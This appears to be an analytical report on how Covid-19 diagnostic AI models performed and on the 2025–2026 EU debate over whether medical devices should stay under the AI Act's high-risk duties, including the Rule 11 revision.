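Researchers began to examine the models almost as soon as they were published. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a living review, updated as new studies appeared. It covers models that combine several pieces of information about a person to predict infection or its course. At least two reviewers extracted the data from each study, and the team used a standard checklist to judge the risk of bias, the risk that a study's design makes a model look better than it is.

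The update that covered studies up to 7 April 2020 included 66 models, 47 of them for diagnosis. All had a high or unclear risk of bias, and the reviewers recommended none for use. One model, meant to recognise severe disease in children, got a perfect score, but its developers tested it on the same 105 children whose data they had used to build it, only eight of whom were severely ill.

The final version of the review by Wynants and colleagues, from July 2022, concentrates on models that predict who will become infected or seriously ill. They assessed 606 of these, counting each test of an existing model separately. They rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The most common faults were poor or incomplete evaluation of performance and samples that were too small.

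The review also found lower performance outside the original data. It measured performance with the C index, roughly the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who deteriorates than to one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Among studies at low risk of bias, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93, while existing models tested on other patients scored between 0.56 and 0.78. These ranges barely overlap, but the two groups did not contain the same models, so the difference is not a direct measure of decline.

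Wynants and colleagues found that a few models, including QCovid and the ISARIC4C deterioration score, performed adequately when researchers tested them in sound studies. Many of the models in the review are simple formulas rather than what most people would call AI, so the results reflect hurried medical statistics as much as machine learning.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every paper from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that presented a new machine-learning model for Covid-19 using chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, narrowed them to 415, checked the quality of the documentation, and then examined 62 in detail. They judged none of the models in those 62 studies to be of potential clinical use.

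Roberts and colleagues, who counted 61 papers in their preprint, found that the choice of patients carried a high risk of bias in 45 of them. Some developers took their Covid-19 images from adults and their uninfected images from children, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Others used public collections that anyone could contribute to, and could not confirm who had been infected. Forty-seven papers reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported a test on outside data, but in one of these the outside collection included the training images.

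Both reviews examined papers, and most of the models in them probably never became products, so the reviews don't measure what share of the CE-marked software was bad. They do show what a hospital risked if it trusted a developer's own figures. Weak models could also reach patients without a company's involvement, and device law hardly applies to a doctor who copies a formula out of a journal. About 160 of the 381 new models in the final Wynants review came in a form ready for use, such as a web calculator or a score sheet.

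### Independent tests in European hospitals

*Commercial AI solutions in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in chest CT* (Jungmann, Müller and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing what companies sold. The study used 500 CT scans from hospitals in Mainz and Cologne. Fifty came from patients with confirmed Covid-19. The other 450 dated from 2018, before the virus existed, so none of those patients could have had an undetected infection. Four companies, including icometrix and Siemens, ran their software on the scans without knowing how many patients were infected. Two radiologists read the same scans, also without clinical information.

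| Reader | Share of infected patients detected | Share of uninfected patients correctly cleared | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 96% | 62% | 21% |
| Company 2 (174 scans only) | 77% | 31% | 24% |
| Company 3 | 62% | 80% | 25% |
| Company 4 | 85% | 60% | 19% |
| Radiologist 1 | 92% | 88% | 44% |
| Radiologist 2 | 79% | 92% | 50% |

The figures leave out two infected patients whose scans showed too little sign of the disease. Company 1's program found 46 of the remaining 48, two more than the better radiologist, but it raised 171 false alarms compared with that radiologist's 56. Company 2's software could process only scans made without contrast agent, and 22% of the patients with such scans were infected. An alarm from the software raised the chance of infection only to 24%, so it was of almost no use to a doctor.

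We cannot match the results to products because Jungmann and colleagues had no agreement to name the companies. They describe all four programs as still under development, which is odd because icolung already had its CE marking. But they tested version 0.6.0, which may have differed from the one in hospitals. The study is therefore good evidence about commercial developers' detection software in the first year of the pandemic, but weaker evidence about any tool used in hospitals.

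A European consortium of hospitals and companies tested its own model before putting it on the market. *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19* (Topff, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which graded how likely Covid-19 was from a CT scan. The developers used 1,286 scans, most from ten institutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the model's agreement with radiologists was 0.78 on scans from the original collection. It fell to 0.62 when independent researchers tested the model on 374 scans from five other hospitals. One reason may be that the developers had removed scans on which every radiologist gave a different grade, which left them with easier cases. Topff and colleagues concluded that the drop limited the model's potential for clinical use.

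A large group did this work carefully and used varied data, but the model still performed markedly worse elsewhere. A notified body that had seen only the first result might well have been satisfied.

### Would independent assessment have helped?

This record can be read as vindicating Rule 11 and the AI Act. Makers could classify their own products, declare them safe and sell them within weeks, while the published research was full of elementary mistakes. Article 10 of the AI Act, on data, now addresses several of those mistakes directly. For example, it requires representative data, and a company that used children as its uninfected group would struggle to show that its data represented adult patients.

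The opposite reading is that a notified body would have found the faults too late or not at all. In recent surveys, a new MDR certificate most commonly took 13 to 18 months, so a program submitted in March 2020 would have reached hospitals between April and September 2021. By then, much of Europe had been through at least two waves and swab tests were plentiful. For a class IIa product, the notified body might have reviewed the documents for a different program from the same company. Notified bodies also work mainly from the maker's own evidence and do not normally run the software on scans from other hospitals. A check before sale also cannot catch faults introduced by later updates. NICE records that version 2.6.0 of Veye Chest introduced a bug, which the company then had to fix.

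The second reading is right about the full procedure but too pessimistic about independent review itself. The first version of the living review covered studies up to 24 March 2020, and the BMJ accepted it on 31 March. Within about a week of their last search, Wynants and colleagues had finished assessing 31 models and had found serious problems by reading the papers. A reviewer can find many of the faults reported in the two reviews within days by asking where the uninfected patients came from, whether any training images are in the test set, and how many severe cases there were.

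Reading documents would not have revealed the drop that Topff and colleagues measured. Someone has to run the program on scans of patients from elsewhere, which takes little time once the scans exist. By May 2020, the developers of CAD4COVID-XRay, a Dutch chest X-ray program, had tested it on 454 images from an independent centre and compared its results with those of six radiologists, according to Radboudumc (2020), one of the hospitals involved. The developers had to arrange this test themselves. If a public body had held a set of scans that developers could not see, it could have tested every chest-CT program the same way and published the results for each by name.

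Such a test would have been rough in March 2020, when European hospitals had few confirmed cases and swab tests missed infections. It would have been much better by the summer, when companies were still entering the market under the old directive and nobody had to check their figures.

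## Should medical devices stay under the AI Act's high-risk duties?

Many of the faults that researchers found in Covid-19 models came from the training data. Article 10 of the AI Act covers training data and will apply to medical devices from August 2028 unless legislators change the law first. The European Commission has proposed removing nearly all of the AI Act's direct duties for medical devices and leaving the device rules to deal with the risks of AI.

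Device makers support removing medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk duties because they think these duties largely repeat what the device rules already require. Opponents fear that patients would lose protections before anything replaced them. Who is right depends mostly on how much the device rules already cover and when any replacement would start to apply.

### What moving the device rules to Section B would do

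The high-risk duties apply directly to medical devices because the MDR and IVDR are in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act. Section B lists laws on aircraft, trains, cars and some other products. AI in those products can still be high risk under Article 6(1), but that classification has few direct consequences.

Under Article 2(2), as the European Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026, high-risk AI in Section B products is subject to Article 6(1), Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which amend other laws, set transitional periods and provide for reviews. The rules on sandboxes apply only once the sector law has incorporated the AI requirements. The rest of the AI Act does not apply, including Articles 9 to 15 and the duties of hospitals.

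If the MDR moved to Section B, the chest-CT reader would still be a high-risk AI system, but the AI Act would no longer require its maker to examine the training data or build in logs. The classification would mainly mark the reader as a product for which the EU's legislators still had to write AI requirements. In the preamble to the July amendment, they say they expect Section B laws to incorporate requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Until that happened, the maker would have to comply only with the MDR.

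Under the wording of Article 2(2), a symptom-checking chatbot in class IIa would also no longer have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, because Article 50, which requires this, is not among the provisions listed as still applying. Article 6(2), which makes Annex III uses high risk, is not listed either, so a triage program that is both a medical device and an Annex III system would seem to escape the high-risk duties on both grounds. A court might read Article 2(2) more narrowly, as removing only the duties that follow from Article 6(1), but the word "only" in Article 2(2) makes that reading difficult.

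### How medical devices stayed in Section A

The Commission made two proposals in late 2025 that differed on whether the AI Act's requirements should apply directly to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed on 19 November, became the July amendment. As proposed, it would have delayed the high-risk duties for medical devices, but MedTech Europe notes that the Act's requirements would still have applied to them directly. The proposal to revise the device rules, COM(2025) 1023, followed on 16 December and would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act.

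Parliament then tried to settle the matter in the first of these files. In the negotiating position it adopted in late March 2026, it went well beyond the Commission and proposed deleting Section A and moving every law in it to Section B.

The member states rejected the change. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a confidential note of 17 April obtained by the news service Table.Briefings, records "no support in the Council" for such a radical change. According to the note, it would have largely exempted medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future, and differences between sectors would have made the law less certain.

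The Council's presidency, which leads negotiations for the member states, offered Parliament a package instead. The Commission could limit AI Act duties where sector law already had similar ones, and would publish guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures. A narrower definition of "safety component" would take some AI out of the high-risk class. Makers would keep their choice of assessment procedure, and their risk management would not have to cover risks the AI does not affect. In case Parliament wanted more, the presidency also asked governments whether they could accept joint technical standards, an exclusion for risks such as radio interference, or the transfer of a few laws, such as the one on machinery.

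Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, contains all three of those extra concessions and most of the original package, but it leaves Article 9 on risk management unchanged. It moves machinery to Section B, but not medical devices.

The machinery transfer shows how medical devices could be moved carefully out of the AI Act's direct duties. The legislators required the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law, covering Articles 8 to 15 as well as quality management, log-keeping, post-sale monitoring and serious incident reporting. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the direct duties would have begun, and makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until the machinery law has its own, so on paper the transfer leaves no gap.

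### The compromise for the laws that stayed

The legislators added Article 2(13) for devices and the other products left in Section A. It allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it. The Commission can limit a duty only if sector law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and if the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection.

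The second condition is stricter. The MDR's rules on risk management may protect patients' health as well as Article 9 does, but Article 9 also covers fundamental rights. If the Commission disapplied Article 9 entirely, overall protection would fall. It could still limit the health and safety part of Article 9, since Article 2(13) allows it to define the scope of each limitation.

Under the compromise, the Commission cannot limit Article 26, which requires hospitals to follow the instructions for an AI system and assign trained people to oversee it. Hospitals would therefore keep these duties, whereas a move to Section B would remove both their duties and the makers'.

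The Commission must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three, so an act adopted on the last day might not take effect until February 2028. That would leave makers six months before their duties begin in August 2028. A company preparing a CT program for that date would have to write much of its documentation before it knew which parts it could leave out.

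The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how makers can build the AI requirements into their existing risk and quality systems, which the AI Act already permits. The guidelines could save small companies a good deal of legal advice, but they cannot remove any duties.

MedTech Europe (2026), reacting to the deal in June, repeated that it wants the AI requirements in the device rules. It could still pursue that aim because the second proposal was pending.

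### The revision of the device rules

COM(2025) 1023 mainly concerns device rules other than the AI Act's high-risk duties. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) explains in *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, that the proposal followed an evaluation that found the device rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. The proposal would end the five-year limit on certificates, let makers rely on a wider range of clinical data, and reduce the notified body's role for products in the middle risk classes.

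The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits that normally accompanies a major proposal, because it regarded the changes as targeted simplifications. It invited comments and received 427 valid responses. Companies and business associations sent 260 of them, about 61%, while consumer organisations sent one. Some respondents supported better alignment with the EU's AI law, but responses weighted this heavily towards business are weak evidence of what patients would want.

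Governments have been much more open to the idea in negotiations on the medical device rules than they were in April. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report of 5 June, notes that several delegations supported a single framework for medical devices that use AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. The shift is partly explained by scope, since in April governments were rejecting the removal of a whole part of the AI Act, while here they were discussing one sector, in a law that could supply its own requirements.

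Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 and, as RAPS reports, largely kept the Commission's text. The health ministers agreed on the Council's position a few days later, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*.

Criticism from TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members sell product assessments, suggests that both positions loosen the AI Act's control over medical devices. After the committee's vote, the association warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its 8 December statement on the ministers' position, *Medizinprodukte*, welcomes some progress but objects to weaker safety requirements for AI. If the association has read the texts correctly, the two institutions now disagree more about how to limit the AI Act for medical devices than about whether to do so.

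### The proposed Rule 11

The same proposal would rewrite Rule 11 of the MDR. This could matter more for some pandemic tools than the dispute over Section B, because AI in ordinary class I software is not high risk under Article 6(1).

Lawyers disagree about what the new rule would do. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reads it as a fundamental change, under which software that produces a clinically useful output for purposes such as diagnosis, treatment or prediction would generally be in class I, whereas today virtually none is. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes instead that almost all medical device software would stay in class IIa or higher.

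The two readings are compatible if Gleiss Lutz is describing where the rule starts and Solicitors Journal is describing where most products end up. The rule could start at class I but have exceptions so wide that few products stay there. The Commission says in its summary of the proposal that the new rules would lower the class of certain software. One of its officials, quoted by RAPS, said the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid unnecessarily high classes.

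Industry is not satisfied with the wording either. COCIR, the association of medical imaging and health IT companies, objects in its position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. The German software maker GAIA supports the aim but told the German health ministry in *Urgent technical adjustment to MDR Annex VIII, Rule 11* (2026) that the draft does not match it.

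The words "inform" and "drive" already appear in MDCG's table for choosing a class. Bristows' *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11* points out that MDCG's guidance presents the current rule as mirroring the international scheme the table comes from. Adding the terms to the rule itself would give manufacturers that rely on the table a firmer legal basis, even if notified bodies and companies kept arguing about what the terms mean.

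The pandemic tools most likely to move down to class I are those now in class IIa. Of the nine designs compared earlier, six can be high risk because of their device class: the symptom checker, the cough detector, the deterioration score, the wearable with a medical claim, the test reader and the clinicians' assistant that suggests treatments. The test reader's class would not change, because the Commission has left the IVDR's classification rules unchanged, as Solicitors Journal notes. A score that predicts who will need intensive care would almost certainly stay in a higher class, because it concerns patients in serious danger.

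That leaves four designs that could move on a generous reading, and perhaps none on a strict one. Much would depend on the disease. A cough detector for a new virus could plausibly be a class I product if the virus causes a heavy cold, but not if it kills one patient in fifty, unless the word "inform" is interpreted to cover any tool whose result a doctor later confirms.

The CT reader is now a high-risk AI system regardless of its instructions. If the second-opinion version dropped to class I, the instructions would determine whether the AI Act's duties applied. The company could certify its own program, as the makers of icolung did in 2020, and sell it within weeks. That speed would be very welcome if the program worked, but nobody outside the company would have checked whether the uninfected patients in its data were all children.

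### The case for moving medical devices

Device makers' best argument is that nobody can judge the AI in a medical device separately from the device. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026) makes this case for MedTech Europe, using the example of a glucose monitor. Olbrechts argues that the risk to the patient depends on the whole device and how people use it, so the experts who assess the device should also assess the AI, under one set of rules.

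Olbrechts weakens this argument by overstating the duplication. He warns that software that detects cancer would need a separate conformity procedure for its AI component, but the AI requirements are part of the ordinary device assessment.

The real duplication is in the two separate tests for product changes and the second designation that notified bodies need. Each body that chose not to apply for this designation would lengthen the queue for assessments. Moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I would remove both problems. A single test for changes could save months when software has to be updated as a virus changes.

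Cost is the other part of the case. According to the Commission's proposal, the sector has more than 38,000 companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized and most with fewer than 50 employees. Paperwork costs roughly the same however many customers a company has. If the AI duties cost €200,000 per company, one with ten hospital customers must recover €20,000 from each, while one with 400 must recover only €500 from each. A university spin-off with one good outbreak model is much more likely to have ten customers than 400.

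The Commission estimates that its simplification measures together would save more than €3 billion a year. That total combines measures as different as less frequent safety reports and longer-lasting certificates, so it cannot be used as an estimate of the saving from the move to Section B. The saving from dropping the AI duties would depend on what replaced them. If the device rules imposed all the same requirements, makers would save the cost of dealing with two laws but would still have to do nearly all of the work.

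MedTech Europe's statements are hard to reconcile. In its campaign with COCIR and DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, it argued that adding AI Act duties to the device rules "does not raise the bar". But Olbrechts promises that data governance, human oversight and logging would remain after the move, and wants the device rules to reflect Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Copying those duties makes sense only if they add protection, and in that case patients would lose that protection until the device rules included it.

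Olbrechts accepts this worry as legitimate. He wants the Commission to write specific AI requirements into Annex I to the MDR and IVDR, with clear starting dates, and to invest in the notified bodies' expertise. On those terms, his proposal would preserve more than the machinery deal, because Section 3 includes hospitals' duties.

### The case for keeping them where they are

The opponents' best argument is that the AI Act's duties already exist and have a starting date, while their replacements under the device rules would still have to be written. This argument applies whether or not the AI Act is well drafted. In its April note, the Council made the same point about all the sectors when it warned of an exemption lasting for the foreseeable future. Sector rules can take years because each needs consultation, legal drafting and technical standards.

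The machinery deal shows that legislators can address this by setting a deadline. It is less clear that the Commission could meet one for medical devices. It already has to write the machinery requirements by August 2028 and the limitations under Article 2(13) a year earlier, and legislators have just postponed the high-risk duties because the standards were late.

Opponents can also point out that the proposal would reduce the notified bodies' involvement for classes IIa, IIb, B and C while removing the AI Act's direct duties. A company might then have fewer requirements to meet, with less checking of whether it met them. The Council's June progress report records that several governments were cautious about the cumulative effect of the simplifications, though it does not link this concern to AI.

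TÜV-Verband wants to simplify regulation by giving makers with a proven record of quality and safety less frequent checks and lower fees, rather than by lowering the requirements for everyone. This would suit an established company that updates its outbreak software every few weeks, but it would not help newcomers without a record, who may well build many of the tools in a new epidemic.

Both associations have a financial interest, since TÜV-Verband's members sell the assessments that MedTech Europe's members pay for. Rule 11 affects that interest more than Section B does, because a class IIa program would still need a notified body after a move to Section B, but a program that fell into class I would not. TÜV-Verband's objection to AI exemptions is therefore less obviously about protecting its members' income than its objection to fewer checks.

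### Which duties the device rules already cover

The table compares the AI Act with the device rules, duty by duty, to test the disputed claim that they duplicate each other. It uses the device rules as they stand, before any revision.

| AI Act duty | What the device rules already require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A continuous process for risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights |
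| Data (Article 10) | Clinical evidence that the finished product works for its intended patients | Quality of the training data, search for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A detailed file on design, risks and tests | Specific information on how the maker trained the model |
| Logs (Article 12) | Tracing of products through the supply chain | Automatic records of how the software behaved |
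| Instructions (Article 13) | Intended purpose, performance, limits and warnings | Help with interpreting the AI's output |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design that reduces errors by users | An explicit ability to override the system, and awareness of over-reliance on it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reliable performance and IT security | Attacks specific to AI |
| Quality management (Article 17) | A full quality system | Procedures for managing data |
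| Duties of hospitals (Article 26) | Very little | Trained overseers, keeping of logs |
| Monitoring and incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents | Interactions with other AI, breaches of fundamental-rights law |

The makers are largely right about five of these duties: documentation, instructions, accuracy, quality management and monitoring. For these, the AI Act adds details to work that a competent device maker already does. The legislators avoided most of the duplication in incident reporting from the start. Article 73 requires device makers to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the device rules already cover injuries and deaths.

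They are wrong about data, logs and the duties of hospitals. The device rules deal with how a product performs, and with few exceptions they place duties on companies rather than on the people who use it. They are partly right about risk management and human oversight.

The MDR's evidence requirements narrow the gap on data, because good evidence that a product works can make up for missing rules on training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on infected adults and uninfected children. The MDR has no rule against this, but it requires evidence that the product works for its intended patients. If the developer tests the model properly on adults from other hospitals, the model will fail, so the developer will not be able to show that it meets the MDR.

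The MDR is less reliable at catching faults that affect only some patients. Suppose a CT program detects 92% of infections in one group of 900 infected patients and 70% in another group of 100. It finds 828 and 70 infections respectively, or 89.8% overall. A company that promised at least 88% has kept its promise, even though the program misses 30% of infections in the smaller group. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the company to look for such differences. The MDR does not require notified bodies to ask about them. A thorough one might ask anyway, but there are dozens of notified bodies, and some will not.

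This comparison also suggests that the Commission has good grounds for using Article 2(13) to limit much of Articles 11 and 17 and part of Article 15. It would find it hard to show that the device rules offer protection equivalent to Article 10 or Article 12. If it applied the conditions faithfully, medical devices would have fewer AI duties, mainly on data, logs and oversight. That would address much of the makers' complaint without a move to Section B, though it would not give them a single test for updates.

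### What each outcome would mean for a pandemic tool

Suppose the CT company plans to sell its second-opinion program in October 2028. If the device rules stay in Section A, the company must meet whatever AI duties remain after the Commission uses Article 2(13). It will need a notified body that can assess both the device and the AI. Each time it changes the program, it must apply two tests, and hospitals must have trained people to oversee the result.

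Moving medical devices on the same terms as machinery would change less than either side suggests. The company would still have to examine its training data and build in logs, but under the MDR. If the revised MDR kept only its own test for changes, the company could lower the alarm threshold without also asking whether this was a substantial modification under the AI Act. Hospitals would no longer have AI Act duties, because the machinery deal does not include such duties. This loss would matter in an epidemic, when the person overseeing the program may be a doctor on loan from another ward.

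If the move took effect before the new requirements were ready, the company would have to follow only the ordinary device rules. Hospitals would be buying a program legally classified as high-risk but subject to no extra duties. A new epidemic in that period would be the worst case, because developers would be working with the poorest data while no rule on training data applied.

If medical devices moved to Section B, a literal reading of Article 2(2) would also exempt a commercial program that ranks emergency patients for ventilators from the Annex III duties. A hospital that built a similar program for its own use would still have to meet them, because in-house devices do not fall under Article 6(1). The duties would also still apply to a simpler triage app that the new Rule 11 put in class I. More dangerous commercial products would therefore be subject to fewer AI Act duties than less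 dangerous ones. Legislators still have time to prevent this by adding one sentence stating that Annex III continues to apply to medical devices.

Other parts of the proposal would help pandemic tools whether or not medical devices stay under the AI Act's high-risk duties. Notified bodies and manufacturers would agree on change plans where appropriate, which would give planned retraining of software that does not learn by itself a legal basis under the device rules. Devices that an expert panel recognised as breakthroughs would get priority and a rolling review, in which the notified body examines evidence as it arrives rather than waiting for a complete file. Hospitals could pass an in-house device to another institution if this served patient safety or public health, so a university hospital could share its triage model with nearby hospitals. The proposal would also give the Commission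 and national authorities new emergency powers.

These measures directly address the time that assessment takes, which is what makes the AI Act's duties so awkward in an outbreak. Removing the duty to examine training data would save a developer a few weeks of work at most, whereas waiting for a certificate commonly takes more than a year.

Companies cannot yet plan for any one of these outcomes. If Parliament and the Council agree on a revision during 2027, it could supersede the delegated acts that the Commission must adopt by August 2027, since Article 2(13) covers only products in Section A. If the talks continue past August 2028, the high-risk duties will take effect, and a later move could remove them. A maker that documents its training data now will be prepared in either case, because it will need those records to explain its clinical results to a notified body, whichever law requires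 them.
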